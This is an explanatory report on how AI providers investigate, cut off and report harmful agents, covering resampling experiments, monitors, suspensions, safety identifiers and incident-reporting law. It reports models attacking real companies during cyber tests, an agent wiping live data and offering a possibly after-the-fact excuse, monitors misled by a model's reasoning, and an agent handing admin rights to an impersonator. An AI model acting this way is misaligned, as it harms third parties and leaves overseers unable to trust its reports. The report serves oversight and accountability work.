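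The researchers used resampling, which means running a model again from a chosen point, sometimes after changing the evidence it was given. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, but in reruns it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The two models' attacks may look alike to a victim, but they suggest different remedies. A deployer could do a lot to restrain Opus 4.7 by stating clearly which systems it may interact with.

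Resampling also showed that an internal research model's judgement was less reliable than it had seemed. The model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but in most replays it kept going. A model can act differently each time it faces the same situation, so an investigator who reads only one session can wrongly conclude that the model would reliably stop.

The researchers also examined activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They found weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

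An investigation can also test safeguards. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But another set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led them to the false conclusion that nothing was real. An investigator who relies on an agent's own account could make the same mistake.

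### Which methods need the provider

| Method | What it requires | Who could use it on a customer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading actions and visible output | The session record | Whoever kept the record |
| Reading the full reasoning | An unencrypted copy | The provider, or an outsider it gives access to |
| Asking the model follow-up questions | The session and the same model | Anyone with API access to the model |
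| Resampling | The session, the same model and stand-ins for its tools | The customer in part, the provider more fully |
| Examining activations | The model's weights | The provider, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Searching for causes in training | Training data and records | The provider |

Only the last two methods need access to the model's internals or its training. In Anthropic's assessment, they produced the weakest results, and most of the results came from reading and resampling. Customers can do some of both, although they can't see the model's hidden reasoning.

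To test the agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, Cursor or PocketOS could replay the saved session 100 times from just before the deletion, using a harmless imitation of Railway's API. Suppose the agent deleted the volume in 40 of those replays. They could then add a sentence stating that the volume holds live data and run another 100 replays. If deletions fell to two, the agent's explanation would seem plausible. If deletions stayed near 40, it would seem more likely that the model made up the explanation afterwards.

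A test like this measures how a model tends to behave and can't prove what happened on 24 April. It also needs enough runs. Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays, but its true rate of attack could still plausibly be as low as about 89%. Even that rate is easily high enough to reject the idea that it would usually have stopped, but 25 replays would be poor evidence of a small improvement.

Customers may also find that the provider has retired the model by the time they run the test. Anthropic's restriction on editing the history before hidden reasoning can be another obstacle, because the point of resampling is often to change the evidence. If the customer drops the reasoning, the agent restarts without it. Restarting from an edited summary, as AISI did, would probably avoid the restriction, but the replay would be less exact. Anthropic could run the original session with its reasoning intact.

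### Can a provider judge its own model?

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of its September assessment, because better settings would solve the problem if a badly configured test was to blame, but blaming Mythos 5 would mean Anthropic had a faulty product. A provider would be even more tempted to clear its own model when investigating a customer's agent, because it could blame the customer's prompt or permissions, and only the provider would have the model's reasoning, which might contradict this.

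The assessment still deserves to be taken seriously, partly because the revised explanation was worse for Anthropic than the original. The company also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, and it admitted that its pre-release tests had given no sign of anything this severe. AISI reached a similar view of the model after studying a different incident with similar methods.

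But Anthropic still chose the experiments and decided how to describe the results. It also wrote that these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. An assessment of four cyberattack exercises can't establish that, though it may be true. Järviniemi and colleagues are more careful and say they have no evidence on whether their findings extend beyond cybersecurity challenges.

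Anthropic has asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four of its incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. Its initial term is eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts from its own incident for a separate review. METR appears to have published no findings from either investigation by early December 2026, so nobody outside the organisations involved has confirmed the explanations of the incidents.

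Another METR investigation gives some idea of how independent such a review can be. In August, two METR employees and a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote in their published summary that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they couldn't query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack, so they couldn't use resampling, the method that overturned the most charitable interpretation of Anthropic's incidents.

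Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR has since gained much wider access, equivalent to an employee's.

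Outside investigators who get more access can't necessarily publish more. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research, leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts. If an incident review were published on those terms, readers would have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they couldn't see, but that would still be much better than trusting only the company whose model caused the harm.

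### What an ordinary customer could expect

An ordinary customer should not expect an investigation like AISI's. AISI had complete transcripts, researchers who could design experiments, an existing relationship with the provider and access to full reasoning. It is also a government body investigating an attack on real people, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to cooperate. Anthropic said in its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), that it looked forward to working with the institute. PocketOS, by contrast, received no answer, as far as the public record shows.

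The effort involved is another obstacle. Järviniemi and colleagues list 22 authors for Anthropic's September assessment, and the individual runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. No company could put that much work into every case where a customer's agent deletes the wrong folder, and most customers wouldn't need it to. If a valid token gave an agent too much access, for example, the deployer can replace the token without knowing anything about the model's activations.

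Much smaller forms of help would still be useful. With a message ID and the customer's permission, a provider could retrieve one exchange, preserve it and check the model's hidden reasoning for an obvious misunderstanding. When several customers report the same kind of accident, it could run a few dozen replays. If it found nothing because it no longer has the records, it could say so, so that the customer doesn't conclude that the model behaved properly.

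Customers can make an investigation easier by keeping the whole session, including the encrypted reasoning and message IDs, along with the model's exact name and a note of what each tool and token allowed the agent to do. An affected third party, such as Shambaugh, has none of these records and can only send the provider a piece of text and a time, so the investigation depends on whether someone there is willing to search.

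## How a provider can cut an agent off, and what that leaves running

Once a provider has traced a harmful agent to an account, it can refuse further requests from that account. The agent then has no model to choose its next step, unless its software can call a different one. But the agent's passwords still work, and programs it has already started keep running. If the account belongs to a company with thousands of other users, they could lose the service too.

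### How much a provider can switch off

A provider can withhold anything from a single answer to an entire model. The table is based on providers' current documentation and customers' reports.

| What stops | Usual trigger | Speed | Who else loses access | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | A check flags the request or the output | Immediate, sometimes partway through the answer | Nobody | No separate route |
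| One conversation (OpenAI's Astra models) | A monitor suspects that the agent has misread its instructions | Possibly after a harmful action | Nobody | The user can sometimes resume in ChatGPT or Codex, but not in the API |
| One end user (OpenAI) | A clear violation, or repeated suspicious activity | For cybersecurity, after warnings and human review | Nobody, if the customer labels its users | Support can review cybersecurity limits |
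| One key | Theft or exposure | As soon as someone revokes it | Every program that uses the key | The customer creates a new key |
| One project (Google Cloud) | Suspected abuse or hijacking | Sometimes without warning, according to customers | Everything in the project, whether or not it uses AI | A form in the customer's console |
| A whole organisation | Repeated violations | From no notice to about a week | All its users | A form, a review button or support |
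| One model version | A legal order or the provider's own decision | The same day, in one case | Every customer | None for a single customer |

When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold for dangerous biology and chemistry, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. The organisation loses access to the model if the requests continue, usually for seven days, so it has about a week to fix the problem. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary restriction that could leave a customer without service, apparently for seven days. The customer can ask support to lift it sooner.

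Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, lets it "throttle, suspend, or terminate" access. Anthropic warns API customers based on violations across the whole account. Members of an organisation on hold can request a review when they log in. Under Google's 2025 rules for Vertex AI, its enterprise AI platform, Google Cloud staff could ask a customer to explain flagged prompts before suspending access. A customer who appeals to Google Cloud has to explain what caused the problem, whether it was intentional and what they have done to fix it.

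A customer can also lose a model without doing anything wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that the company could not sort its users by nationality. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass that had worried the government. In the meantime, a company whose agents ran on Fable 5 could switch to another Claude model but could not appeal.

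### Safety identifiers

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends giving each end user a pseudonymous label, called a safety identifier, made by hashing their username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string of characters and is hard to reverse. The customer attaches this string to every request the user makes. A random internal ID protects privacy better, because someone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for matches.

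A visitor who hasn't logged in can get a session ID. A block on that ID is easy to escape, because the next visit may produce a new one.

The identifier replaced an older field called `user` and is still optional, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. It doesn't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a customer has to send it to each one separately. Other companies accept similar labels. Vercel, which passes customers' requests to many providers, forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*.

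When OpenAI suspects a user of a violation, it may hold back the answer while it runs extra checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier the customer assigned to that user, and all later requests to GPT-5 with that identifier return an error. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, and it is unclear whether a customer may give a wrongly blocked person a new one. The customer has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

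Without user identifiers from the customer, OpenAI may be unable to separate one user's requests from everyone else's, so its cybersecurity guide warns that OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. But identifiers work only if the customer is honest. An attacker with its own API account could invent a new identifier for every request, so a provider still needs the power to suspend an organisation.

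### One abusive user among 10,000

Suppose a company offers a coding agent to 10,000 people through a single OpenAI key, and one of them uses the agent to break into strangers' networks.

If the company doesn't send identifiers, OpenAI can tell that some of its requests look like attacks, but not who is making them. The company has to find the person in its own logs, if it keeps any. If OpenAI suspends the organisation for seven days, 9,999 innocent people lose the agent for that time. A new key wouldn't restore access, because the suspension covers the whole organisation.

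If the company does send identifiers, OpenAI can suspend the one linked to the problem without cutting off the other 9,999 people, and can tell the company which one it is. The company can then look up the account, examine what the agent did and cancel any passwords stored for that user. If the user turns out to be a security tester with permission, the mistaken suspension will have reduced only one person's access.

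However, the provider can still cut off the whole organisation after repeated violations, and an abuser who opens five accounts gets five identifiers. The company therefore has to check who is signing up.

### Stricter checks under zero data retention

Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) face the same cybersecurity suspensions, but OpenAI also blocks their individual suspicious requests, presumably because it can't review the text later. The resulting error can arrive after the customer's software has received part of the answer. Software that runs tool calls should therefore wait for the complete call, or it might act on an incomplete command.

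A law firm whose agent examines a client's malware could run into these errors often. Special access for security work would help, but OpenAI approves that separately from ZDR, so the firm would have to apply for both.

### Stopping an agent that has misread its instructions

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system the company has built for its Astra models. The system is closer to a malfunction alarm than Private Safety Processing is. It reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model has misunderstood its user, concentrating on sensitive data and destructive changes. A flag means that somebody should review the agent's work, not that the user broke a rule.

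Whether OpenAI can stop the agent depends partly on how the developer built it. In the Responses API, OpenAI can block a conversation if the software uses one of three features that help link its requests: saved reasoning, a continuous connection called a WebSocket, or OpenAI's own compaction. If the software uses none of these, OpenAI can alert the customer but doesn't stop the agent automatically. OpenAI's Chat Completions API doesn't have this monitoring.

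The monitor runs at the same time as the agent, so a harmful action may finish before the monitor detects it. Such a monitor would probably have reported the PocketOS deletion only afterwards, but it could do more to limit the damage from an agent deleting thousands of files one at a time.

Each alert also includes a `request_paused` field. OpenAI says a value of "true" confirms only that it registered the block, not that the agent stopped. The customer's software still has to stop sending out actions, save the records and bring in a person. It should not retry automatically.

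According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a ChatGPT or Codex user can sometimes read the findings and let a paused task continue. A stopped API conversation can't resume, and customers using zero data retention (ZDR) don't get a detailed explanation. Without one, it's harder for a hospital or bank using ZDR to work out whether the agent was doing anything wrong.

### What keeps running

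Perez points out that when a provider stops the model, the agent's program keeps running. If Anthropic had closed Cursor's account just after the PocketOS deletion, the Railway token would still have worked for anyone who had it. Scripts and scheduled jobs that an agent has started, and payments waiting in a queue, also don't need another answer from the model.

The agent may also switch to another model. Services such as Vercel's can send a request to a different provider, along with the person's safety identifier. But the second provider may never have seen that identifier, so the first provider's block may have no effect there. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh reportedly used several providers' models. If an agent runs on downloaded weights, no provider can remove the model from the deployer's computer.

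These gaps may help explain why so many harmful systems are never stopped. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 kept for analysis. That figure may be too high, since a short incident report can leave out how the incident ended. In cases involving agents, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop them, not the legal authority.

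### Who can revoke the rest, and in what order

| What to stop | Who can do it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program and scheduled jobs | Deployer, or the company hosting its server | Copies on other machines |
| Logins through a company account | Identity provider, the service that manages the company's logins | Tokens that other services issued |
| Access to code | Code host, such as GitHub | Code the agent has already copied or changed |
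| Access to databases and servers | Cloud host, such as Railway | Deleted or altered data |
| Payments | Bank or payment firm | Payments that have gone through |
| The model's answers | Model provider | Everything above |

The deployer can usually cancel its own tokens without waiting for these companies to act. When an agent malfunctions, a sensible order is:

1. Cancel the credential that could do the most damage next, such as the one for payments or the live database.
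2. Stop the program and anything that restarts it, but keep its files and logs.
3. Cancel pending payments, messages and scheduled jobs.
4. Revoke the agent's other credentials, including any it found or created, and stop any agents it started.
5. Cut off the model until somebody understands what happened.

Cancelling the credential comes first because it works whichever model the agent is using. Cutting off the model can come last because a deployer who controls the program can stop it without the provider's help. If two people are available, they should do the first two steps at the same time.

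Agents that hand work to other agents complicate the fourth step. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those held by sub-agents. Ordinary passwords and tokens usually don't work that way. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's session from removing its identity and permissions, and warns that leftover permissions can become a backdoor. Deleting everything at once would be a mistake because it would also delete the records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a separate "suspended" state, which removes the agent's access but preserves the records.

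If the deployer is the attacker or can't be reached, the provider should act first. The companies that issued any stolen passwords can cancel them. A victim can sometimes stop an agent without knowing whose it is. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face stopped them four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, according to Perez.

A badly designed suspension can hinder the customer's investigation. Tanveer116004 (2026) reported on a Google Cloud forum in May that Google had suspended a live project over suspected hijacking. According to the post, the suspension took the service down and locked its owners out of the logs and keys they needed to investigate. Nobody has confirmed the account, but a provider that suspects a stolen key should leave the owner a way to replace it.

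### When stopping does damage

A chemical plant can't simply be switched off, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. Perez uses it as an example of a machine that people have to shut down in a planned sequence. Some agents' jobs can't safely be stopped partway either. A hospital's agent might cancel a patient's old prescription and lose access to its model before entering the new one. Another agent might pay 300 of 500 suppliers and stop before recording the payments, so whoever restarts the job pays those 300 again. A half-finished data migration can leave new orders in one database and the customers' addresses in another.

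The provider often can't tell from the conversation whether it is safe to stop. It does have gentler options:

- Throttling limits how fast the agent can work. It buys time when an agent is sending thousands of emails, but does nothing about a single destructive command.
- Pausing gives a person time to review the work and let it continue. It suits a migration better than ending the conversation, though a payment or database operation may time out in the meantime.
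- Requiring approval lets the agent keep working while a person checks its riskier actions. OpenAI recommends this to customers doing sensitive cybersecurity work, but the customer's own software has to enforce it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing an agent's permissions where a full stop would cause significant loss, and agreeing on notice periods in advance. For instance, a payroll agent might keep permission to read records but lose permission to send money. This suits an established customer whose agent has malfunctioned, but a provider should not give the same notice to a customer who is using an agent to steal.

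If the next action could cause serious, irreversible harm, the provider should stop the agent even if the clean-up will be messy. If the harm would be smaller or reversible, pausing the agent and asking the deployer is usually better. Deployers can make either choice safer by designing jobs that can restart. For example, if every payment has its own reference number and the payment firm rejects duplicates, a second attempt won't pay anyone twice.

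### Wrongful suspensions

OpenAI has admitted wrongly deactivating at least one account. In October 2026, it cut off a security researcher known as @log4j for "cyber abuse" after the researcher used the account to study the software in their own Samsung television. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to the email reproduced in 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* reports that an OpenAI engineer had already called such blocks "mostly accidental".

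Whole companies have lost access too. On 17 April 2026 Patricio Molina, the chief executive of Belo, posted that Anthropic had suspended more than 60 of the company's accounts without explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) quotes the post and reports that access returned after 15 hours, apparently because the suspension was a false positive. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, written the same month by alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, describes a similar suspension of about 70 users and reports that even the account's administrators had received no warning. The company was still waiting for an answer a day later, so it is not known whether Anthropic had a good reason.

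Those cases involved staff accounts. *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports a case closer to the danger for agents, in which an organisation lost its account while a user was using Codex to write commands for a server migration. The post attributes the loss to a false alarm. That is plausible because such commands can resemble an intruder's, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

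Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%.

The figures don't prove 新智元's conclusion that appeals are almost useless, because many of the people who lost their appeals may have broken the rules. But some people with a good case probably never appealed, so the number of wrongful bans could be higher than the number overturned. The totals also don't separate companies running agents from people using a chatbot. Even so, 42,000 reversals in six months is more than 200 a day, and a company whose agents handle live orders can't wait long for one.

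### Acting on a stranger's complaint

A stranger harmed by an agent has no way to stop it directly and can only ask the provider to act. Google Cloud has a form for reporting abuse by someone else's service. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes acting on user reports as well as the company's own detection, though an affected third party may not be a user.

A provider shouldn't shut down an agent just because somebody asks. A competitor could invent a complaint, and a thief could pretend to be the account's owner. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

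How much proof a provider needs should depend on what it plans to do. A plausible complaint with a time and some identifying text should be enough for it to preserve matching records for a short period. It should read a customer's session only if it has evidence of real harm, such as a server log. It should pause the agent only if its own records match the complaint and the harm is continuing or likely to recur. Suspending a whole organisation should require evidence that the customer is responsible or has ignored warnings, unless only a full suspension would prevent serious harm.

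Suppose a hospital reports at 2 a.m. that an intruder is copying patient files, and sends the intruder's commands with the time of each one. The provider finds the same commands, in the same order and at matching times, in one account's outputs. The account might belong to a security tester hired by another hospital department. But pausing a legitimate test would delay it by a few hours, while waiting could expose thousands of patients' files. The provider should pause the agent and then ask the customer for an explanation.

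Shambaugh's complaint was a good reason to preserve the records and contact the operator, but not to cut the agent off immediately, since that would not have removed the post. A suspension would have become reasonable if the agent had continued.

Perez proposes that a government order to stop an agent should identify the activity, give reasons, set conditions for starting again, and expire unless renewed. Providers could sensibly follow the same rules. Anthropic's notice to Belo did not identify the rule Belo had supposedly broken, so Molina would not have known what to fix even if there had been a real problem.

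## Whom the provider should warn, and what the law allows

The provider sometimes learns of the harm before the victim does, for instance when it reviews a customer's records and finds commands sent to somebody else's server. It then has to decide whom to warn and how much to tell them. Few laws require it to tell the victim, and several limit what it can reveal.

### The customer and the victim

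When an agent malfunctions, the provider should usually warn the customer first. The provider knows which account the agent used and roughly what the agent did, and the customer can cancel passwords and restore data. Telling a customer about its own traffic also doesn't breach anyone's confidentiality. The obstacles are mostly practical. The contact address may belong to whoever pays the bills, and if the account belongs to a company like Cursor, the deployer won't get the warning unless that company passes it on. Customers who use private monitoring may already receive an alert.

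In cases of misuse, the provider should warn the victim before the customer, because a warning could tip off a customer who is attacking someone. If someone has stolen the customer's key, the customer needs to know too, but the provider can block the key before sending the notice.

The provider often knows less about an affected third party. A tool call might contain a server's internet address and the commands the agent issued, but not the owner's name or any sign of whether the commands worked. But a short message with the time, the address and what to look for could let the owner fix the vulnerability before the intruder returns. Criminals send similar messages, so the owner may take it for a scam. Sending it through a national cybersecurity agency may help.

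Providers have sent such notices. Anthropic notified affected organisations in 2025 while it was still investigating the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. It also says it notified everyone affected by the four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. In one of those incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. The company's users also had reason to want a warning, but probably only the company knew how to reach them. Anthropic ran the agents in these tests itself, so it had no customer's secrets to protect. If a customer had run them, Anthropic would have had to be more careful about what it revealed.

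### Other customers and other providers

After several similar accidents, a provider may realise that other customers are at risk. Suppose it finds that one version of its model tends to look for stray passwords when a login fails. It could advise every customer to keep powerful tokens out of the agent's reach, without naming anyone who had an accident, so confidentiality is hardly an obstacle. The provider may still hesitate because the pattern is uncertain, the notice would embarrass it, or attackers could exploit the weakness.

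To find such patterns, the provider needs people to report accidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper also reviews the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and finds that six clearly described a channel for reports. The other five may have channels that their frameworks don't mention, but a victim would have to find them some other way.

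Warnings between providers matter most in cases of misuse, because an attacker who loses one account can continue with another company's model. Providers could share internet addresses, malicious code and descriptions of an attacker's methods, but sharing names is riskier. If OpenAI had passed on the name of the researcher it wrongly banned for studying a television, other companies might have banned the researcher too, and an appeal to OpenAI wouldn't have reversed their decisions. Providers also compete with each other, so competition law limits what they can tell each other about customers.

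Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have had an information-sharing agreement since 2025. In November 2026, governments and companies promised to do more in the Paris Call, committing to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", including rapid alerts (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). These measures are meant to cover serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. Alerts could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments.

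The declaration's details are much weaker than its promise. The signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for an alert and did not address how a company should handle a customer's confidential data. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained the declaration lacks teeth, and noted that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government listed nine of each. If Anthropic banned an attacker who then moved to Google's models, the declaration would not require Anthropic to warn Google.

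### Confidentiality and data protection

API contracts usually treat a customer's prompts and outputs as confidential, except where the law requires disclosure. A voluntary warning to a third party doesn't fit that exception, so a provider that quotes the customer's prompts in its warning may breach the contract, even if it has correctly identified the victim.

The GDPR adds another limit when the warning contains personal data. A customer is unlikely to have instructed its provider to send an employee's name to a third party, and a provider that sends it without that instruction acts as a controller and needs its own legal basis. That basis could be protecting someone's life or a legitimate interest, such as stopping a theft. If the provider relies on a legitimate interest, it must weigh that interest against the rights of the person identified in the warning.

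A useful warning rarely needs to identify anyone. A company whose server an agent has entered needs to know when the agent got in, which machine to examine and which password to change. It may want the attacker's name later, but it doesn't need the name to act on the warning.

### The US Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects emails and other data that people store with a computer company. It bars companies that offer certain services to the public from knowingly revealing the contents of their customers' communications. "Contents" includes information about what a message means, so revealing a summary can also break the law.

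The law allows several exceptions. A company can disclose contents if the customer consents, or as needed to protect its own rights or property. In an emergency, it can also give contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The PocketOS deletion would not have qualified, because nobody's life was in danger. An agent interfering with an emergency department might qualify, but the emergency exception would still not allow disclosure to a private hospital.

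Whether the Act covers a model API is unsettled. Among other services, the Act covers "remote computing", which means storing or processing data for the public, and a model API does process customers' data. But the Act protects this data only if the provider has no permission to look at it for any purpose beyond storage and processing, and many providers reserve the right to review prompts for abuse. A provider could also argue that a prompt is a message to the provider itself, and the recipient of a message can normally disclose it. A customer would answer that it is using a tool, not corresponding with anyone. Both positions are reasonable, and the answer could differ between a customer on standard terms and one whose data the provider has agreed not to read.

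A cautious provider will probably act as though the Act applies. Limiting a warning to a time and an internet address may not be enough to comply, because the provider may have learned both from the contents of a tool call. Getting consent in advance would be simpler. API terms could permit the provider to tell a victim the time of an intrusion, the affected system and the technical traces to look for, without naming the customer. Most honest customers would lose little by agreeing.

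### Why a victim may need a court order

Suppose an agent has copied a shop's customer list, and the shop wants to know who ran the agent. A provider will not normally name the account holder on request alone. This is sensible, because someone could make up an attack to find out who a critic is.

In the US, the shop can sue an unknown defendant and ask the court for permission to subpoena the account details. The judge can consider whether the claim is plausible before the customer loses its anonymity. The Stored Communications Act allows a company to give account records, such as a name, to a private person, but the provider's contract or another privacy law may forbid it.

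The prompts and outputs are harder to get. If the Act covers the API, the shop generally can't force the provider to hand them over with a civil subpoena, because the Act has no exception for civil subpoenas. The shop would have to identify the customer, then ask the court to make the customer produce its own copies or consent to the provider releasing them. If the Act doesn't cover the API, the shop can seek the records directly from the provider. Police investigating a crime have other options, including a warrant.

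All this can easily take longer than the usual 30-day retention period, so the shop should first ask the provider to preserve the records, which the provider can do without revealing anything.

### When a provider calls the police

OpenAI has published one of the most detailed policies of any provider on contacting police, but wrote it for violence in ChatGPT conversations, not for customers' agents. Critics have attacked the company both for reporting people and for failing to report someone.

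In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and that it might refer them to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry reaction. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier but had not told the police. Machine Brief's *OpenAI Would Now Alert Police About the Canadian Shooter* reports that the company then published new protocols on when to involve them.

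OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains the process. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. If they see signs of serious harm, OpenAI investigates in more detail. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and asks mental health and behavioural experts for help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because a dangerous person may never mention a target, a weapon and a time in the same conversation.

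That flexibility should help OpenAI catch cases that a strict checklist would miss, but it also makes mistakes more likely. OpenAI doesn't publish how many people it refers or how many of them turn out to be harmless, so outsiders can't tell whether the balance is right. Users can appeal a ban, but armed officers may already have visited them by then.

The policy would be hard to apply to a customer's agent. A person planning violence in ChatGPT has an account with OpenAI, but the person behind an agent may be one of a customer's 10,000 users, whom OpenAI knows only by a pseudonymous label, if at all. The police would need the customer to identify that person. Most agent accidents also involve no crime, so the police can do little about them. A provider has better reason to call the police when somebody is directing an agent to attack a hospital or a power station. Even then, it should normally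 warn the victim as well, because the victim can disconnect a server much sooner than the police can find the attacker.

### Which incidents the law requires companies to report

It makes more sense to warn regulators about patterns than about emergencies, because they can compare incidents at different companies, demand explanations and require changes. Four provisions in AI laws, including two articles of the EU's AI Act, contain reporting duties that could matter here.

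| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Company that makes a high-risk AI system, usually to national authorities | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
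| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model, to the state | Critical safety incident, as California defines it | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Systemic risk is the EU's label for the most capable general-purpose models. A frontier model is roughly the American equivalent.

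The AI Act uses "provider" for both the maker of an AI system and the maker of a model. In Article 73, "provider" normally means the company that built the agent, not the one whose API the agent calls.

A serious incident under the AI Act is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
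- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California sets a different threshold. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a critical safety incident there can be unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", or loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It can also be a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, broadly, the danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in one incident.

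### Testing the laws on a hospital

Suppose a software company builds a scheduling agent on a provider's API and sells it to a hospital. One night in December 2026, the hospital asks the agent to remove duplicate appointments, and the agent wipes the whole booking system. Staff discover this at seven the next morning and cancel the day's clinics. They restore the bookings from a backup that evening, and nobody is hurt.

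California's SB 53 would not require the model provider to report anything, because nobody stole the model, the damage was far from catastrophic, and no one was injured. If a cancelled appointment had led to an injury, the provider would have to decide whether the deletion counted as "loss of control", which the definition doesn't make clear. The hospital didn't want the deletion, but the agent was working on its task and using permissions the hospital had given it.

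New York's RAISE Act would not yet apply. Once it takes effect, the result should be the same as in California, with a shorter deadline for anything reportable. An earlier version of the Act required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the legislature then adopted California's definition, under which a single injury can matter.

In the EU, Article 55 already applies to the model provider. The code of practice gives a provider only two days to report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure after it learns of its model's involvement. A hospital can count as critical infrastructure, but the staff reversed this disruption in a day. If the backup had also been lost, the provider might have had to report. It can be hard to tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. Crane, for example, waited more than 30 hours without learning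 whether Railway could recover his data.

A patient's death would also make the incident serious, even if the deletion caused it only indirectly. The hospital would know about the death, but the model provider might have only a routine-looking command in its logs. The code of practice partly addresses this by asking developers to check sources such as media reports and to give outsiders a way to contact them. The provider could still easily miss the incident if neither the hospital nor the software company contacted it.

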